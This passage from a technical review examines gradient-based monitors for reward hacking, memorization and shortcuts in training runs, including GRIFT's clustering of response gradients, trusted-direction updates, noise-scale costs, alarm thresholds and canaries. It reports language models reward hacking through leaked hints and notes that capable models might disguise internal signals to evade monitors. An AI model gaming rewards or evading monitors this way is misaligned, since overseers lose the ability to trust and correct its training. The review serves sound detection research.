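2. Add small trainable matrices, called adapters, to these layers. For each response, compute the gradient of −ln P(response) with respect to the adapters only.
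3. Multiply the gradient by a fixed random matrix, which compresses it to 1,024 numbers, and rescale the result to length 1. This is the response's fingerprint.
4. Divide the fingerprints into two clusters with k-means, which places two centres so that the total squared distance from each fingerprint to its nearest centre is as small as possible.
5. Ask a judge to read the 16 responses closest to each centre. The cluster with the smaller share of genuine solutions becomes the hacking cluster, and every response gets a score based on its distance from the two centres.

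The random matrix roughly preserves the angles between gradients. For vectors of length 1,

squared distance = 2 − 2 × cosine of the angle

so GRIFT groups responses by the direction in which they push the parameters, and the size of the push plays no part. The choice of layers helps too. On logic problems, using five layers instead of all of them raised the detection score at step 5 from 73% to 83% and made the method 3.6 times as fast.

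### How well it detects hacks

To find out which maths and code responses were hacks, Wang and colleagues replaced the correct hint with a wrong one. They counted a response as genuine if the model still gave the right answer, and as a hack if the answer was right only with the correct hint. For the logic problems, which contain no hint, GPT-5 judged whether the reasoning supported the answer.

They compared GRIFT with two other detection methods. TRACE cuts the reasoning short at several points and forces an answer, since a model using a hint can answer correctly before it has reasoned through the problem. A chain-of-thought monitor is another language model that reads the reasoning and looks for signs of cheating. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged responses that are actually reward hacking with the share of all reward hacking cases that were flagged.

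| Task | GRIFT | TRACE | Chain-of-thought monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | about 80% | about 60% | about 40% |
| Code | about 80% | about 60% | about 10% |
| Maths, early in training | 76–77% | at most 53% | at most 43% |

F1 can make a detector look better than it is when hacks are common. If two thirds of the responses are hacks, flagging every response gives an F1 of 80% for finding hacks. The make-up of the clusters is better evidence. On code, genuine solutions made up 55–59% of one cluster and about 9% of the other. On maths, the shares were 75–82% and 23–36% over the first 15 steps. The clusters clearly separate the two kinds of response, but more than 40% of the "genuine" code cluster were hacks.

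The judge hardly noticed these, labelling 94–100% of the responses it inspected in that cluster as genuine. GRIFT works as long as the judge ranks the two clusters correctly, which it did at every checkpoint, so a mediocre judge can be enough. But the comparison with the chain-of-thought monitor isn't quite fair, because the judge was GPT-5.3 and the monitor was a much weaker Qwen2.5 model, although both used the same instructions. GRIFT's practical advantage is that it extends 32 careful judgements to thousands of responses. We don't yet know whether it beats a strong judge that reads every response.

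The method broke down on maths at step 20, when hacks made up 92% of responses and F1 fell to 16%. K-means explains this. Splitting the data into shares a and 1 − a, with centres a distance D apart, reduces the average squared distance by

a(1 − a)D²

When only 8% of responses are genuine, isolating them gains only 0.074D². An even split along some other difference, such as the topic of the problem, gains more if its centres are just over D/2 apart. Wang and colleagues argue that detection matters less once hacking dominates, which is reasonable. However, the formula is symmetric, so hacks should be just as hard to isolate when they make up only 8% of responses, which is when a laboratory would most like to find them.

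A model's internal signals are an obvious alternative to gradients because a monitor can read them while the model writes. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) is one example. In the GRIFT experiments, clustering internal signals gave an F1 of 61–66% on maths in the first 15 steps, compared with 67–77% for gradients, and a linear classifier trained on the signals stayed near 50%. The classifier's poor result may be due to the set-up. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), a linear probe flagged nearly all the hacking responses it was given, with few false alarms, even after the probe had been used to shape the reward during training.

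### Training on filtered responses

Wang and colleagues also used GRIFT to reduce hacking. They stopped reinforcement learning before hacking became dominant, at step 10 for maths and step 20 for code, and had the model answer all the training problems again. They kept the responses with correct final answers, removed those that looked like hacks, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. The table shows percentage accuracy for a 3-billion-parameter model. "True" accuracy counts only answers that pass the hint-swapping test.

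| Training | Maths, true | Maths, with hint | Code, true | Code, with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompts without hints | 48.4 | | 36.5 | |
| No intervention | 5.7 | 67.9 | 16.2 | 81.9 |
| Stopped early, no fine-tuning | 30.5 | 42.0 | 19.6 | 49.5 |
| Fine-tuned on a random selection | 32.0 | 45.8 | 15.9 | 54.6 |
| Filtered with TRACE | 35.0 | 47.1 | 15.4 | 67.2 |
| Filtered with GRIFT | 37.1 | 45.7 | 23.3 | 32.8 |

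Stopping early, at step 10, accounts for 24.8 of the 31.4 points gained on maths (from 5.7% to 37.1%). Fine-tuning on randomly selected correct answers adds 1.5 points, and selecting with GRIFT instead of at random adds another 5.1. GRIFT's lead over TRACE is about 9 of the 440 test problems.

The code results are more convincing. Fine-tuning on a random or TRACE-filtered selection made the model worse, while GRIFT improved it and reduced its reliance on the hint. On logic problems, GRIFT raised accuracy from 45.6% to 53.5%, compared with 48.3% for random selection and 50.4% for TRACE.

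These tests filtered the responses once. Repeated filtering would reward the model for producing hacks that the filter misses. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) warns against exposing monitors to this kind of pressure, because capable models can learn to disguise their internal signals. Nobody has yet shown whether they can also disguise their gradients.

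### Grouping gradients is not measuring disagreement

GRIFT's success is not evidence that the noise scale or coherence can detect hacking. Suppose all gradients have length 1, hacks all point in one direction and genuine solutions all point in another, at right angles to the first. If hacks make up a share a of the responses,

coherence = a² + (1 − a)²

This is 0.82 when either 10% or 90% of the responses are hacks. It can also be 0.82 when there are no hacks, if each gradient combines a shared direction with a smaller one unique to that gradient. The noise scale is 0.22 in all three cases. In the first two cases, clustering separates the two groups perfectly, and the judge then identifies which group is hacking.

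A result from Moya and colleagues suggests why the distance between the groups is worth watching. Let h, c and r be the average gradients of ln P(response) for hacked, correct and rejected responses, p the share of responses that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted responses that are hacks. For very small steps,

growth of ln(hacks / correct responses) = p(1 − p) × [(h − c) · (c − r) + q|h − c|²]

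If h and c are equal, hacks don't gain on correct responses, and there is no difference between the group averages for clustering to find. The second term is never negative, so a larger distance between the groups makes them easier to separate but can also make hacking grow faster. GRIFT measures only part of this distance, because it uses a few layers and ignores the gradients' lengths.

### Drift in the direction of updates

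Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, looked at the accumulated change in each weight matrix since the start of training. Singular value decomposition writes this change as a sum of simple parts:

change in weights = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one input pattern v and pushes the layer's output in one direction u, with strength σ. The first part is the strongest, so u₁ is the dominant direction of the update. The team measured drift by taking the cosine between u₁ at step 20 and u₁ at step 80.

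In a clean run, the cosine averaged about 0.8 across layers. In a run with leaked answers in the prompts, it was roughly 0.2 lower for nearly every type of weight matrix, and it was below 0.1 in some of the least consistent layers. Comparing the five strongest directions instead of one showed the same pattern.

This measure tracks one run over time and does not compare examples. It is also hard to use as an alarm. A cosine of 0.6 is hard to interpret without a clean run on the same task for comparison, and a model might change direction because it has moved on to a new skill. In these experiments, ordinary training reached about 90% of the maximum reward within about 50 steps, mostly by hacking, so comparing steps 20 and 80 confirms the hacking only after it has happened. The evidence comes from one 3-billion-parameter model and one dataset, and Deng and colleagues call it preliminary.

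Their remedy is to train briefly on clean examples, find the K strongest output directions of the resulting change, and keep only the part of each later gradient that lies along them. With K = 1, the new gradient is u₁u₁ᵀ times the old one, where u₁ is the strongest direction. If u₁ is (1, 0), an output change of (3, 4) becomes (3, 0). With larger K, stronger directions get more weight. The table shows the average reward on prompts without the loophole.

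| Method | Peak | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| Penalty on large gradients | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.000 |
| Sharpness-aware training | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.000 |
| Trusted directions, K = 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Trusted directions, K = 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Trusted directions, K = 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Constraining the updates clearly prevented the collapse over this period. But ordinary training had also reached 0.505 before it collapsed, so stopping it at the right moment would have preserved most of the benefit. An engineer with enough clean problems to find trusted directions could set aside some of those problems and watch for a fall in accuracy on them. It is also unclear how much the choice of directions matters, since restricting updates to any few directions should slow the learning of a hack. Repeating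 the experiment with random directions would test this.

### Gradients that follow the answer format

Any method that interprets similar gradients as similar reasoning faces a further problem. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) put questions from each of five benchmarks, covering trivia, reading, maths, science and code, into seven answer formats. Some formats asked for true or false, some for one of four options, and one for structured text (JSON). This let them compare the same questions in different formats and different questions in the same format.

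They computed gradients on 64 examples from each of the 35 combinations and averaged the cosines between examples. Because gradients within a dataset also vary, they corrected the result:

corrected cosine = average cosine between datasets A and B / √(average cosine within A × average cosine within B)

If the average cosine is 0.04 between two datasets and 0.1 within each, the corrected value is 0.4. The measured value was about 0.4 for different tasks with the same type of answer, and about 0 for the same task with different types of answer. This pattern held in models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, from early pretraining to the finished chatbot.

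This doesn't overturn the GRIFT results. Each GRIFT test used responses from one model on one kind of task, so the format varied little. Hacked and genuine maths responses were also about equally long (299 and 288 words on average at step 5), and clustering the text itself gave an F1 of only 58%. Kim and colleagues studied short supervised answers, while GRIFT uses gradients from long chains of reasoning, where the format of the final answer may matter less.

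The risk is greater in a training run that mixes maths, code and multiple-choice questions. Two clusters could just separate the formats, and the judge would label one format as hacking if hacks were more common there. A change in the model's writing style could also rotate the dominant update direction without any hacking. Engineers could reduce the first risk by clustering each format separately. A stricter test would present the same problems in two formats, with equal shares of hacked responses in each, and check whether the clusters divide the responses by hacking or by format.

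## Cost, sampling error and false alarms in a training monitor

An alarm for memorization or shortcuts requires measuring gradients many times during a training run and deciding which readings to investigate. The noise scale takes almost no extra computation, but it is hard to measure precisely and even harder to turn into a reliable alarm.

### What the measurements cost

The method that measures the noise scale with almost no extra computation uses the gradients that separate processors compute in data-parallel training. *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (Gray, Tiwari and colleagues, 2024) points out that this doesn't work on a single processor and that its precision depends on the number of processors. Many systems add up the gradients from several small batches before each step, and engineers can use those gradients instead.

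Per-example gradients take up far more memory. Storing them requires the batch size times the number of parameters, as *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) notes. For a model with a billion parameters and a batch of 512 examples, at 4 bytes per number, that is about 2 terabytes. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) compares gradients without storing them. In a layer that multiplies its input a by a weight matrix, one example's gradient is the product of a and the error signal δ at the layer's output, so

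g₁ · g₂ = (δ₁ · δ₂) × (a₁ · a₂)

For a layer with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs, the program handles 4,096 numbers per example instead of the 4.2 million in the full gradient. Long texts take more computation, because each token adds its own product to the gradient and the exact calculation compares every pair of tokens, which makes 16.8 million pairs for a text of 4,096 tokens. For a layer and text of this size, the method in *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (2026) estimates gradient lengths with about 128 times fewer operations than comparing token pairs, and 32 times fewer than computing each gradient in full.

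*Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness* (2025) measures how distinctive each example's gradient is within its batch. Taking this measurement slowed the training of GPT-2, a small language model by current standards, by about 10%, from 3,864 to 3,471 tokens per second. The method uses inner products between examples' gradients, which coherence and stiffness also require. With older code, Carlini and colleagues found that a form of private training that limits the length of each example's gradient took 10 to 100 times as long as ordinary training.

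Gray and colleagues measured per-example gradients in only the normalization layers, with almost no slowdown. The noise scale of the whole network was about 1.4 times that of these layers. But they found this ratio in ordinary language model training, and it might not hold if memorization affects some layers more than others, as it did in AlexNet.

Gradients for whole groups, such as hospitals, need less memory than per-example gradients. If each processor draws its examples from one hospital, it computes that hospital's gradient anyway. To compare the direction of that gradient with the average, the processor has to keep a copy until the average arrives, which takes about 4 gigabytes for a billion parameters. A history of the gradients can also be kept in little memory by storing compressed summaries. *Randomized Matrix Sketching for Neural Network Training and Gradient Monitoring* (2025)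 used such summaries to monitor a 16-layer network on MNIST for five epochs, which took 1.7 megabytes instead of 335.

### Why one batch is not enough

Suppose |G|² is 1 and tr(Σ) is 1,000,000. The noise scale is then a million, about the highest value in the OpenGNS language models. For a batch of 10,000 examples, the squared length of the batch gradient averages

1 + 1,000,000/10,000 = 101

Only 1 of the 101 is signal. With eight processors, each has 1,250 examples and a gradient whose squared length averages 801. The standard estimator recovers the signal by subtraction:

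(10,000 × 101 − 1,250 × 801) / 8,750 = 1

If the first squared length happens to be 1% too low, at 99.99 instead of 101, the answer is −0.15.

The size of such errors depends on how many directions the noise is spread over. If it is spread evenly over 20,000 directions, the estimate of |G|² from one batch has a standard deviation of about 1.1, more than the true value. In simulations with a noise scale of 1, Gray and colleagues found that using single examples as the small batches gives the most precise estimate. With a noise scale of a million, using single examples would reduce the standard deviation only from about 1.1 to 1.0.

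Merrill and colleagues averaged over 4,096 batches, which divides the random error by 64 and reduces the standard deviation in the example to 0.017. If the noise were concentrated in only 200 directions, the standard deviation would start near 11 and fall to 0.17, so even an average over hundreds of batches could be too noisy.

Merrill and colleagues took their measurements at saved checkpoints, so the model didn't change while they collected data. With 64 documents of 4,096 tokens in each batch, one measurement uses about 1.07 billion tokens. OLMo 1B trained on 4 trillion tokens, so 500 measurements would increase the number of tokens processed by about 13%.

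Using the training batches themselves avoids this cost, but the model changes while the readings accumulate. Engineers usually smooth the readings with a moving average:

new average = α × old average + (1 − α) × new reading

The table shows the effect of α in the example with 20,000 directions, where the true value is 1.

| α | Standard deviation of the smoothed estimate | Readings until 90% of a sudden change shows |
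|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 22 |
| 0.95 | 0.17 | 45 |
| 0.995 | 0.05 | 460 |
| 0.999 | 0.02 | 2,300 |

Aach and colleagues used a setting of 0.95 for language models and 0.995 for image models. If the monitor takes a reading every ten steps, a setting of 0.995 would delay most of the signal by about 4,600 steps. A lower setting would respond sooner but produce more false alarms.

### Setting a threshold

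If a monitor checks a run 500 times and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a healthy run will produce five false alarms on average. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one is 99.3%. Smoothing makes neighboring readings similar, so the alarms tend to cluster, but the average is still five.

One solution is to make each check stricter. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a run at 5%, each of the 500 checks can have a false-alarm rate of only 0.01%. Estimating such a rare event takes a lot of clean data. Jing, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, give the minimum as

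clean reference runs = number of checks / false-alarm rate − 1

That is 9,999 runs for 500 checks. Their alternative is to record only the highest reading in each clean run and set the threshold from those maximums. At the 5% level, this takes 19 clean runs, however many checks there are, and the threshold is the highest reading in any of them. A new clean run then has at most a one-in-twenty chance of exceeding it.

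Jing and colleagues tested this on the 18 steps in which a diffusion model generates an image, rather than on training runs. With one of their two signals, the threshold based on maximums caught 99.6% of memorized images and falsely flagged 5.0% of the others. The stricter check-by-check method caught 99.4% and falsely flagged 1.7%, but it flagged images later. They excluded borderline images, so detection would probably be harder in practice.

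The 5% false-alarm guarantee also holds only on average over possible sets of reference runs. With only 19 runs, there is nearly a 5% chance that the threshold's actual false-alarm rate is above 15%.

The reference runs also have to resemble the run being monitored. Because the noise scale depends on the loss and the learning rate, an alarm set at a noise scale of 500,000 tokens would go off in many successful language model runs. A monitor should compare each reading with reference readings taken at the same training loss, learning rate and batch size. In a language model with 111 million parameters, Gray and colleagues found that the noise scale responded to the learning rate as McCandlish and colleagues had predicted, but not to the batch size, so engineers can't rely on that prediction to correct for a different batch size.

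Training a laboratory's largest model 19 times to calibrate an alarm is impractical. Smaller models might serve as references, since Aach and colleagues found similar noise scales across model sizes at the same loss. But their largest model had a billion parameters, and nobody has shown that a threshold set on small models works on a much larger one.

Even a well-calibrated monitor can produce mostly false alarms if problems are rare. Suppose 5 of 100 runs have a problem and the monitor catches 4 of them. With a 5% false-alarm rate, it will also flag about 5 of the 95 healthy runs.

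### Simpler tests

Engineers can test for many of these problems directly, without gradients:

| Test | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out data | overfitting that harms predictions on new data | memorization that does no such harm, and shortcuts that also work on the held-out data |
| Planted canaries | memorization of rare, random text | shortcuts, and memorization of text unlike the canaries |
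| Suspected cue removed or reversed | reliance on that cue | cues nobody suspects, and memorization |
| Gradients compared between groups | features that help in one group and hurt in another | shortcuts that hold equally in every group |

Held-out loss is the obvious first check, but it can keep improving while a model memorizes, as Sule and colleagues found with diffusion models.

A canary is a random sequence, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits, that engineers insert into the training data. After training, they rank it by probability against all the sequences they could have inserted. Carlini and colleagues define

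exposure = log₂(number of possible sequences) − log₂(rank of the canary)

A canary ranked first among a billion possible sequences has an exposure of about 30, and one ranked thousandth has an exposure of about 20. In a small language model, a canary's exposure reached 8 after three epochs. In a run on half as much data, exposure peaked at epoch 10, just as held-out loss reached its minimum.

Canaries also make thresholds much easier to set, with no need for reference runs. If the model hasn't memorized a canary, every rank is equally likely, so the probability of an exposure of k or more is about 1 in 2ᵏ. For the 0.01% false-alarm rate needed with 500 checks, the threshold is about 13.3.

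Carlini and colleagues used canaries to test Smart Compose, Google's model for completing sentences in emails. They inserted each canary between 1 and 10,000 times into the training data and trained the model on a billion sequences. The rarest canaries showed no sign of memorization. Those inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, far too low for anyone to extract them.

The most direct test for a shortcut is to change the suspected cue and see whether the predictions change. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes researchers who added and removed audio artifacts to test fake-voice detectors, and others who slightly changed the equalization of music recordings, which shouldn't affect how a classifier labels them. Such tests measure the harm directly, but they require knowing which changes to try. None of the 26 shortcut detection methods in the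 survey's table checks whether the gradients of different examples agree or conflict.

### Where gradients could still help

Gradient signals are most attractive when data are too scarce or labels too unreliable for a good held-out set, as in some of the early-stopping tests.

Gradient signals could also help find the training examples that caused a problem, which a rise in held-out loss doesn't identify. If engineers have even a few trusted examples, they can take the inner product of each training example's gradient with the average gradient on the trusted set. A negative value means that a small step on that training example would raise the trusted loss. The method in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* computes these inner products during training, in a single backward pass. This approach would still have to beat a simple ranking by cumulative loss, which matched retraining scores better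 than the gradient signals did on image data.

A conflict between the gradients computed on two hospitals' data could also help engineers find an unsuspected shortcut. Training without one hospital's data and then testing the model on it would be a more direct check, but that requires another training run.

A search of arXiv found no laboratory that reports using gradient statistics to watch for memorization or shortcuts in its own training runs, though laboratories may have described such monitoring elsewhere or kept it private. Laboratories do report using these statistics to choose batch sizes. According to Gray and colleagues, OpenAI measured the noise scale while training GPT-3 for this purpose. Gray and colleagues did the same with their 111-million-parameter model and reduced its training time by 18%.

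### A test with planted problems

Small image classifiers are a good place to test a gradient monitor, because researchers can train hundreds of them and plant the problems themselves. A reasonable design would be:

1. Train 99 clean reference networks. Record the gradient measure at fixed levels of training loss, compare each reading with the average at that level, and set the threshold at the fifth-highest maximum. This gives a 5% false-alarm rate and a steadier threshold than 19 runs would.
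2. Train 40 new networks under each of five conditions: clean data, clean data with an earlier drop in the learning rate, 5% wrong labels, a shortcut that varies between two groups, and a shortcut that is equally strong in both. The shortcut could be a colored square in the corner that matches the class in 95% of one group's images and 80% of the other's, or in 90% of both.
3. Include some rare but correctly labeled images in every dataset, to see whether the monitor confuses them with mistakes.
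4. Apply the simpler tests to the same networks at the same false-alarm rate. For language models, canaries would take the place of wrong labels.

The early drop in the learning rate tests whether a change in settings can trigger a false alarm for memorization. Any comparison between groups should fail to detect the equally strong shortcut, so an alarm in that case would need another explanation.

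The researchers should report how many of the affected networks each test detects, how early, and how much computation it takes. For individual examples, they should count how many of the planted wrong labels are among the 5% of images the monitor ranks most suspicious. A random ranking would find 5% of them, and cumulative loss would probably find most. The gradient signal is worth using if adding it to the simpler tests detects more problems, or detects them sooner, without raising the overall false-alarm rate.

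Anyone who knew about the shortcut could expose it immediately by removing the square. For a fairer comparison, one team should plant the shortcuts and another should look for them without knowing what they are. The second team could test only the cues it thought of, but a conflict between groups of examples might point it to one it had missed.
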